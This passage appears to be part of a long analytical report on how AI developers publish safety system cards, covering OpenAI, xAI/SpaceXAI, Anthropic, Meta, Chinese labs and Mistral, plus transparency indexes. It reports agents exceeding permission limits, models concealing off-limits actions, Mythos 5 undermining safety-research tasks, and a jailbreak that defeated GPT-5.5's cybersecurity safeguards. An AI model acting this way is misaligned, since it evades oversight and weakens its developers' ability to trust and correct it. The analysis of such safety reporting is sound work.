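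None of the three tests would excuse every omission in the table. GPT-4.1 needed a card if the test is new parameters, but OpenAI exempted it because it did not advance the frontier. The Pro models may well have advanced the frontier, but OpenAI exempted them because their parameters were not new. Each explanation is defensible on its own, but a developer that uses both can omit a card for a new model that does not advance the frontier and for a more capable product built on an existing model.

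The new-model test is the simplest, but it fails whenever extra computation matters more than extra training. The new-system test catches those cases, though it could require a report for every added tool or changed time limit. A new-capability test best fits the purpose of a safety report, but a developer cannot know whether a release has a dangerous new capability until it has run the tests that would go into the card. Once it has the results, publishing a short summary takes little work. A sensible rule would therefore require a full card when capabilities change and, in every other case, a brief note explaining why the developer is relying on older results. California's lawmakers later had to choose their own legal definition.

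### GPT-5.5 Pro and the GPT-6 series

OpenAI came close to that rule with GPT-5.5, seven weeks after GPT-5.4. In the introduction to the card of 23 April 2026, OpenAI says it "generally" treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) notes that the company updated the card to describe the additional safeguards when it opened both versions to programmers the next day. The March complaint may have encouraged this openness, but OpenAI had used almost the same wording for GPT-5, so it may just have returned to its earlier practice.

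The separate results show that the setting can matter. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80% when OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. OpenAI reports the Pro result in the text but not in the chart. On a set of biochemistry tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to its Pro setting was about five times the gain from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5. A rule that required tests only for newly trained models would not have required OpenAI to measure the larger gain.

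Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and applied the matching safeguards. It had also decided beforehand to investigate further only if it saw a 30% jump in biochemistry. For the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, it tested GPT-5.5 with large amounts of test-time compute, which answers part of the objection about Pro. It skipped Pro in the hacking exercises because the ordinary model had already reached the top of the scale.

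Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, accepted the proxy in most cases but objected that OpenAI showed GPT-5.5 Pro well ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking without giving any scores for GPT-5.4 Pro. Readers therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the additional computation. The scores missing from the earlier card made the next one less useful, even though OpenAI had by then resumed some of the tests.

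For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported how performance changes with the effort a model spends on a problem. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners could use the models, and promised an updated version for the general release. Access to this preview was limited, unlike access to the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI still published a card.

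In August, OpenAI updated two of the models in ChatGPT without changing their names, and again published a card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the August versions from the July versions, which remained in use in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI tested the updated models for harmful content at their lowest reasoning settings, where most use occurs, and for dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to estimate an upper limit. This addresses the scope problem better than a single proxy does, because it matches the setting to the risk being tested.

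By the time of the GPT-6 series, OpenAI was reporting safety results even for models that were not its most capable. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are less capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI found no clear improvement in Sol's cyber capabilities over its predecessor. On a test of attacks against recently disclosed software flaws, Sol succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts and Luna in none, compared with 31.5% for Astra. By the reasoning that Heidecke gave for GPT-4.1, neither model would have needed a report, but OpenAI added a long appendix to the Astra card with results for both in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It did skip the biology tests for the Critical level on Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the High level.

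OpenAI also wrote an appendix for "dots", its always-on agents, which run on Astra. Each agent has its own cloud computer and browser and can work for long periods without new instructions. OpenAI referred readers to Astra's results for dangerous capabilities, but it ran new tests for the risks that come from persistence. In one test, it sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of them containing attacks, and recorded no successful attack.

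Another test gave an agent a series of tasks with different permissions. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for exceeding the intended limits when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, but the model was the same in both cases, and a test of single tasks would not have revealed the increase.

The Next Web (2026) reported the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch that paying customers were also due to get a Pro version. Astra had already reached the highest level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, so the Pro version's extra computation could not raise its rating there. A separate test of the Pro setting would be more informative in biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High, below the Critical level.

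## Grok 4 and the developers that published no safety report

When OpenAI released its Pro models without their own cards, it could refer users to a card for a closely related model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no such card when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk told viewers that the model was "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). That description made it hard for xAI to claim, as OpenAI had with GPT-4.1, that the model was not advanced enough to need a report.

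xAI had promised less than Google. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had never joined the White House commitments. It had signed the Seoul ones, which set no deadline for a report on a particular model. xAI had also skipped the report before. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the safety documents of seven developers. It found no model card for Grok 3, and no safety tests in xAI's announcement of that model.

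### What users found

The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok made antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, but Axios noted that Musk and his team did not mention the comments in their hour-long demonstration of the new model.

Users soon noticed odd behaviour in Grok 4 too, and xAI confirmed two problems. When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a viral meme about the MechaHitler episode and repeated it. When someone asked what it thought about a topic, even the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. In response, xAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation) and published the changes.

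A safety report limited to the usual tests for help with weapons or hacking would probably have missed both problems, but one that also covered everyday behaviour might have warned people. xAI was more open than most competitors in one respect, because anyone could read the new instructions. A year later, only two of nine large developers, xAI and Anthropic, published any of their system prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

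### An assurance that tests exist

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and a break from "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Marks works for a competitor, so his criticism warrants some caution, but anyone could check that xAI had published nothing. He based his complaint on what other developers did, not on anything xAI had signed. That makes it better evidence of a norm than the complaints about Google, which were mostly about broken promises.

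Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals" on Grok 4, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a system card existed or would be published, whereas Google had said that its report was coming.

Hendrycks was in a good position to know, as a co-author of at least three of the benchmarks that xAI later reported for Grok 4. But even readers who believed him learned very little about whether the tests had revealed a serious problem, because his statement would have been true whether the model had passed every test or failed them all.

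Marks asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. He could learn this only if xAI published an account of its testing. A low score on a hacking test, for example, means little if the model refused to try, so readers need to know whether the developer turned off the safeguards for the test. Publishing also gives developers a reason to be careful, because other people can repeat the tests and find mistakes.

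### The card of August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. The date is marked "last updated", so an earlier version may have appeared after Nolan's article of 17 July. The card has seven pages plus references, and nearly all of it concerns safety.

| Test | What it measures | Result for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of clearly harmful requests that the model answers | 0% after rounding |
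| AgentHarm | Share of harmful multi-step tasks that it accepts | 14% |
| AgentDojo | Share of attempts to hijack the model that succeed | 2% |
| MASK | Share of questions on which it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie | 43% |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 47% (human experts: 38.4%) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems with virology experiments | 60% (human experts: 22.1%) |
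| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking exercises without hints | 43% |

These figures are for the version that programmers use. The version on Grok's website scored 71% on the virology test, more than three times the expert baseline. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It still concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk overall. It did not test the model's knowledge of radiological or nuclear weapons, saying that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

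The card was more candid than readers might have expected after xAI's silence in July. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out the 43% result on MASK, especially since xAI had already instructed the model to be honest. But readers learned of the virology result six weeks after the model's release. xAI also did not say when it had run the tests or installed the filters. It reported on the versions "now available to our customers", so the card does not show what xAI knew at launch and neither confirms nor contradicts Hendrycks's account. xAI included a test of political bias but did not discuss the model's searches for Musk's opinions.

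The criticism may have prompted the card, but xAI had other reasons to publish one. It noted that the results applied to customers "including in the EU", where new rules for general-purpose models had taken effect that month. Businesses that resell a model also want a document to show their own customers. Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), refers buyers to xAI's card for test results and advises them to run their own evaluations.

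### Longer cards in 2026

xAI did not return to releasing models without documents. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September, about when Willison (2025) described that model as new. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reused the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which makes it easier to compare the models.

xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026, after SpaceX acquired it (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). That month the company was late with a model card again, this time by six days. It released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Park complained in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) that there was no model card. SpaceXAI published its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on 14 July. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August,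 the day of that model's release, and the company corrected several results in it five days later.

The Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards are much longer than the Grok 4 card, but most of the additional pages describe what the models do well. SpaceXAI states in both that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. About eight of the 22 pages in the Grok 4.5 card cover safety, roughly as many pages as the whole Grok 4 card has. The Grok 4.6 card has more than 40 pages, and about eleven cover safety.

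OpenAI's card treats a model's ability to speed up AI development as a possible danger, while SpaceXAI's presents it as an achievement. SpaceXAI says that an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying 297 ways to make itself run faster, and that three of its changes are now used in production. The company reports scores for this kind of work but does not compare them with any risk threshold.

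In biology, SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 is below the thresholds in its safety framework, but the card does not give their values. The model scored 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The card for Grok 4 includes a human baseline of 22.1% for comparison, but the card for Grok 4.6 does not. SpaceXAI concludes that the model offers limited help to someone who already has training, which does not address how much it would help a beginner.

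Another apparent improvement is the fall in the rate of dishonest answers on the MASK test, from 43% for Grok 4 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying, and readers can't tell how much of the fall is due to the model.

The two 2026 cards also show why it helps when several developers publish. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. In the Grok 4.5 card, Grok 4.5 leads with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with 0%. According to a footnote, Opus 4.8 refused every task. For the next card, SpaceXAI took competitors' scores from their own system cards where it could, because those developers had tested without safeguards. Opus 4.8 then had 78.1%, and GPT-5.5 had 81.8%, ahead of both Grok models.

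SpaceXAI also published results that had worsened. In one set of jailbreaks, 3.9% of attacks succeeded against Grok 4.6, compared with 1.5% against Grok 4.5, and the newer model's rate of dishonest answers rose to 1.9%. The company was less open about outside testing. It thanked 14 organisations by name for running benchmarks, almost all of which measured ability, but did not name the outsiders who it said had confirmed its findings on hacking.

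### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are Chinese companies, and Mistral is French. All three release open-weight models and publish documents about them. The Free Systems index of model cards includes all three, but a document can count as a model card without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities.

DeepSeek published a technical report on R1, but it contained no safety tests. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, that report had 22 pages, while Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17, about ten of them on safety tests. DeepSeek did tell other engineers a good deal about how it had trained R1, which is the kind of information that OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4.

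The same test can appear in a technical report or a safety report. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, gives a CyberGym score of 43.2% in the technical report on its GLM-5 model. Z.ai presents the score as a measure of skill, and the Future of Life Institute did not count it as risk assessment. In a safety report, Z.ai would also have had to explain whether a model with that score could help a criminal, and what the company had done to address that risk.

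By June 2026 the institute had found no tests for dangerous capabilities or misalignment in the documents for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3. The institute does not cover Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral answered the institute's survey, where they could have given their reasons. One explanation others have suggested is that Chinese developers answer to different rules. Chinese law requires filings on algorithms, security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content, and a company that breaks the rules risks fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover. The institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments.

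The explanation is incomplete, because a filing with a regulator does not inform the public, and the institute found no national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers the most extreme risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but under a later article developers would test only for help with cyberattacks. The institute's reviewers also criticised Chinese companies for "complete passivity" in waiting for government guidance on the gravest risks.

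Chinese rules cannot explain why Mistral published no safety report. The reviewers report that its leaders consistently play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of the most advanced models. People who hold that view may see no reason to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. They also may not care much if safety researchers think they should, in which case the expectation Bicchieri describes would have little effect on them.

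A defender of all three companies could also argue that open weights make a safety report less necessary. Anyone with enough computing power can test such a model without the developer's permission, while outsiders who want to test GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards depend on OpenAI. This is an advantage, but such tests come after the release and can be expensive, as the accidental biology test of GPT-5.2 Pro showed. Outsiders can use open weights to check a developer's results, but they can't learn from the weights what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

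### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most complete comparison of these companies with a stated cutoff date is the institute's Summer 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected information on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

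The table's last column shows how many of four kinds of test the institute found in the developer's documents: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research, and misalignment.

| Developer | Model | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Kinds of test reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C+ | B- | 4 |
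| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C+ | B- | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | 0.88 | F | D | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | F | D | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | D- | D | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | F | D- | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | D- | 0 |

The last column is the most useful for judging who follows the practice. Four American developers reported all four kinds of test, xAI reported three, and the other four companies reported none. xAI still scores lower overall than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because the index also covers harm that products have already caused. The reviewers gave xAI an F in that area and cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors.

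The grades depend heavily on the institute's choices, since it selected both the indicators and the experts, one of whom leads an advocacy group for AI regulation. The information-sharing grade depends partly on whether a company completed the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could publish excellent safety reports and still lose credit for opposing that call. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The results are too imprecise for fine distinctions. OpenAI's score of 2.28, for example, appears as a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text.

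The index relies mainly on public documents, so companies earn credit for disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot distinguish poor safety work from good but unpublished work. If DeepSeek tested V4 thoroughly in private, it would receive the same F for risk assessment as a company that had run no tests. The grades are therefore more useful for finding out which companies publish than for judging whose models are safe.

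The findings on xAI also soon became outdated. The institute assessed the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, although xAI had produced one for Grok 4.20 in April. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes", including a lack of data on AI research. SpaceXAI published such data in the Grok 4.5 card in July, the month the index appeared.

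## Claude Mythos Preview: a 244-page card and the dispute over thin and long reports

In the year before April 2026, critics of AI developers mostly complained about safety reports that were late, partial or missing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). The company had given the model only to selected organisations, including Microsoft and Apple.

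Anthropic kept the model off general sale largely because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws before criminals find them. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for security work only.

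### What fills the pages

A day after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected it by removing a quotation that came from a different model and updating the account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. The corrected version has 245 pages, including nine of front matter.

| Chapter | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 6 | Training, outside testing, the release decision |
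| Safety framework tests | 31 | Biological and chemical weapons, automation of AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | Hacking exercises and attacks on real software |
| Alignment | 91 | Honesty, reckless actions, evasion of monitoring, analysis of the model's internal workings |
| Model welfare | 39 | Interviews with the model, its preferences, a psychiatrist's assessment |
| Capabilities | 15 | Scores in coding, science, mathematics and other skills |
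| Impressions | 20 | Examples of the model's output that staff found striking or amusing |
| Appendix | 27 | Harmful requests, bias, attacks on the model when it uses other software |

The welfare chapter concerns whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally, a question on which Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain.

These proportions are odd for a model that Anthropic withheld because it was too good at hacking. Cybersecurity takes up seven pages, about a third of the space given to the staff's favourite examples. Anthropic put most of the detail in a separate technical post, so readers have to look outside the card to judge the decision to withhold the model. In *Claude Mythos*, his review of the card, Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) skipped the cybersecurity chapter because he thought the card was the wrong place to learn what the model could do.

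### Why publish without a release

This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not put on general sale. The company said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing the next generation and its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy also required it to publish an analysis when it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already assessed, but that analysis could have been much shorter and published outside a system card.

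The 2023 White House pledge covered public releases, so it arguably did not require a report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic published one anyway, extending the practice to a model with only a few users. OpenAI did the same in June with its GPT-5.6 preview.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold the model. Readers know why Anthropic withheld it, but they cannot work out from the policy how much weaker at hacking the model would have had to be for a general release.

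### Disclosure against interest, or publicity

The card contains several admissions that reflect badly on Anthropic, and people tend to trust statements more when they harm whoever makes them. Anthropic said it had discovered oversights late in testing that put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of relying too heavily on the model's written reasoning to monitor it. It also acknowledged that its conclusions depended increasingly on opinion, because the model had reached the top of many objectively scored tests. It reported that its models had, on rare occasions, taken actions that were clearly off limits and, even more rarely, had seemed to conceal them.

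The card is also good advertising. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) compared Mythos Preview with the best competitor on 18 tests and found it ahead on 17, by a median of 13.1 points. All the figures came from Anthropic, and nobody had independently verified them. Ars Technica was also sceptical, writing that the model was "supposedly" too good for general release. A post on the personal blog kuber.studio, *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), opened with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would hold back GPT-2, a model that now looks harmless.

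A claim that a model is too dangerous to sell could be a warning or publicity, because it also implies that the model is extraordinarily good. Anthropic's admissions about its own testing are harder to explain as publicity, since few customers would be impressed that the company had nearly underestimated its own model.

Mowshowitz said he was taking Anthropic's word about the hacking. He argued that the company had publicly identified many bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, and that a false claim would quickly have backfired. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on evidence outside the card.

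The sharpest dispute was over alignment. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of advanced AI development, compared it to the cleverest candidate in imperial China's civil service exams, who would write superb essays on Confucian ethics because he could predict what the examiners wanted. He argued that Anthropic could truthfully claim only that the model had record scores on the company's alignment tests. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that Anthropic should have treated visible signs of unwanted strategic thinking as warnings instead of training them away.

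Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had drafted some of the language, replied that the card was fairly clear that such methods would not be good enough for a superintelligent system. He conceded that his early drafts had been blunter and that he would have liked more time on the wording. Soares welcomed the blunt passages but still objected to the repeated praise of the model's alignment. The critics could base much of their case on results that Anthropic had chosen to publish, but they disputed the company's summary of those results.

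### Page counts and the charge of thinness

In a July 2026 exchange, the AI researchers David Rein and Andy Jones put the report for Claude Fable 5 at about 319 pages, Meta's at 160, GPT-5.6's at 77 and Gemini 3's at 26. Mowshowitz also gives 319 pages for the Fable 5 card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and says he had to skip various things because of its length. Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 was under 20 pages. By September 2026, the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* described a card of more than 200 pages as "as per usual".

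*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) counts roughly 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Page counts can also mislead. Samadi (2026) points out in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that Google divided its evidence on Gemini 3 Pro between a short model card, a report on its Frontier Safety Framework and a supplement on methods. In the model card, Google says the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but readers need the framework report to learn what those levels are. A count of 26 pages therefore depends on which documents one includes.

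Meta has changed its practice since being criticized for thin reporting. In spring 2025, Nolan judged its Llama 4 card about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its later Muse models, Meta promised Safety & Preparedness Reports that would explain its reasons for deployment and acknowledge where its evaluations fell short. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* begins with the tests for catastrophic risks and the evidence behind the launch decision.

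Samadi praises Meta for reporting Muse Spark's risk both before and after safeguards. Meta did the same in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Without safeguards, that model reached the "high risk" level, and Meta released it after judging that the safeguards reduced the risk in every domain to "moderate or lower". Reporting both risk levels shows readers how much depends on the safeguards working. Meta also published a separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* for a mode in which several AI agents work on a problem together, whereas OpenAI had often relied on the ordinary model's card for its comparable Pro products.

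OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 drew a similar complaint in April 2026. Mowshowitz, who had just read Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, called OpenAI's "stingy" and "pretty thin". On a test of planted instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, down from 99.8% for GPT-5.4, but he found no description of exactly what OpenAI had measured. The section on bias had a single score, 0.0112, and he could not tell whether that was good. He did not expect GPT-5.5 to pose big new risks, but he relied partly on other people's reactions to the model because he doubted that OpenAI's tests would detect a hidden problem.

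Yet the same card contains a disclosure that would be valuable in a report of any length. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from confirming that the final version worked.

### Four questions about one result

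Samadi argues that longer reports can be opaque in their own way, and that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a test to a decision. One way to check this is to take a single result and ask four questions:

1. Can a reader tell how the developer ran the test?
2. What result would have changed the developer's decision?
3. Who checked the result?
4. Can readers compare it with other developers' results?

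The Mythos Preview card, for example, describes a virology trial in which Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult task that researchers had already published. The marking scheme listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Who wrote the procedures | Number | Average critical failures |
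|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Six more people had only the internet, and they did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

Anthropic describes the method well. It gives the group sizes and the 16-hour limit, and says it used a version of Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards. It also says the Opus 4.5 group could spread the work over four days and the later groups over three. These details help readers interpret the odd result that people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. The groups were probably too small, or their conditions too different, for a gap of one failure to mean much. The improvement with Mythos Preview calls for some of the same caution. Outsiders could not repeat the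 trial because Anthropic does not print the marking scheme with the results, though secrecy is easy to defend for a test of this kind.

The second question is harder to answer. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the trial's average of 4.3 was well above that. But Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks where 0.80 was notable. Anthropic gives no formula for combining such results. It applied its safeguards for known biological weapons anyway, so fewer failures in the trial would probably have changed little.

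Anthropic had a clearer rule for its expert red-teaming. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would point to CB-1, the level for known weapons. CB-2, the level for novel weapons, required a 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4, which pointed to CB-1 but not CB-2. Readers can see which scores would have counted against that conclusion.

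Even a clear threshold can change. In April, Anthropic defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" people develop novel weapons. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, and said it would probably revise the wording. In the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) instead asked whether a model could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. It judged that Mythos 5 could not, though much less clearly than with earlier models. Although Anthropic was open about the change and had a reason for it, a threshold is a poor guide to a developer's future decisions if the developer can redefine it as its models get closer.

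Some much shorter cards do better on this question. OpenAI tied the 2024 release of GPT-4o to a rule in its safety framework at the time, which barred the company from deploying a model whose risk in any tracked category was still high after safeguards (Samadi, 2026, *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*).

The amount of outside checking varies from test to test. Anthropic does not say who graded the virology procedures. In a related trial, outside experts graded the participants' plans. For a test of biological sequence design, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics graded the model's work by the same standard it had used for 57 human participants.

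Comparison across developers is the weakest point, since the virology trial included no other company's model. The closest shared measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. xAI had reported 60% for Grok 4 eight months earlier, and both companies used the same human baseline of about 22%. Campsie and colleagues warn that developers often run the same benchmark with different tools, settings or subsets of questions, so the higher score doesn't establish that Grok 4 had more knowledge of virology.

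Mowshowitz wants every developer to run every test that any other developer runs, which would make comparison much easier. One of his readers pointed out that the more organisations handle a test, the more likely its questions are to leak into training data and spoil it.

### Bad results under a good headline

A long card gives critics more to check against the developer's summary. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula checked the 319-page Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card in this way, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use.

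CAISS also identified three areas in which safety had got worse:

- The UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour.
- Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection.
- The model handled the risk of self-harm less well.

Anthropic had disclosed all of this, but CAISS complained that it had done so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

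The complaint is stronger for some of these findings than for others. Anthropic mentions the decline on suicide and self-harm in its executive summary, but only after saying that the models performed similarly to earlier ones. The evidence on prompt injection is mixed, because Anthropic describes results "broadly comparable" to those of two recent models and also reports the best score yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan.

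The sevenfold increase is the best example of what CAISS objected to. Anthropic omits it from the summary's paragraph on alignment, which describes Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch announcement also described the level of misaligned behaviour as low. Both descriptions could be accurate, because seven times a very small rate may still be small, and Simula doesn't give the underlying rates. But a reader who stopped at the summary would not know that a government institute had found a large change for the worse.

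CAISS also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without notifying the user. Anthropic wrote in the card's first version that its limits on help with developing rival language models "will not be visible to the user", and a commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage the day the card appeared. On 11 June, Anthropic revised the card and changed the safeguard so that such requests would go to an older model and people using Anthropic's apps would see a notice. Anthropic gave no reason for the reversal in the change log.

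Simula reports no reply from Anthropic to the analysis. CAISS also found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about comparisons with other models and about test questions in its training data.

In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Readers could learn more about the company's view of its models from this less reassuring headline than from many pages of test scores.

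### Whether disclosure rose as cards grew

Even the longest cards have large gaps. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's card has a section on training data, but it describes the data only in general terms, as a mix of public, private and synthetic material.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers these subjects as well as safety. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point, including training data, energy use, risk tests and the number of users. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage developers to share more and to track whether they did.

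| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers collected | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 was real, but much of it came from the new method. Companies could earn points for information they first made public in their submissions, and on average they disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggested that the index itself had contributed to the improvement.

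The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. xAI received 14 points, the joint lowest score. But the newcomers do not explain the whole decline, since companies from the previous edition also lost points: Mistral 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some of those losses may come from the new indicators, but others reflect real reductions in disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model.

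The 2025 edition came out before the Mythos Preview card, so it cannot show whether the very long reports of 2026 changed anything. Anthropic's cards had already grown by then, from fewer than 20 pages to the 124 that Samadi counts for Claude 4, but the index would hardly register such growth. Ten of its 100 indicators come under the headings for risks and model mitigations, and some related ones, such as risk thresholds, are listed elsewhere. Each indicator is worth at most one point, so a developer that already reported its risk tests could add a hundred pages of alignment tests without raising its score. The scores reveal little about the depth of safety reporting, but they give no evidence that companies became more open about everything else as their cards got longer.

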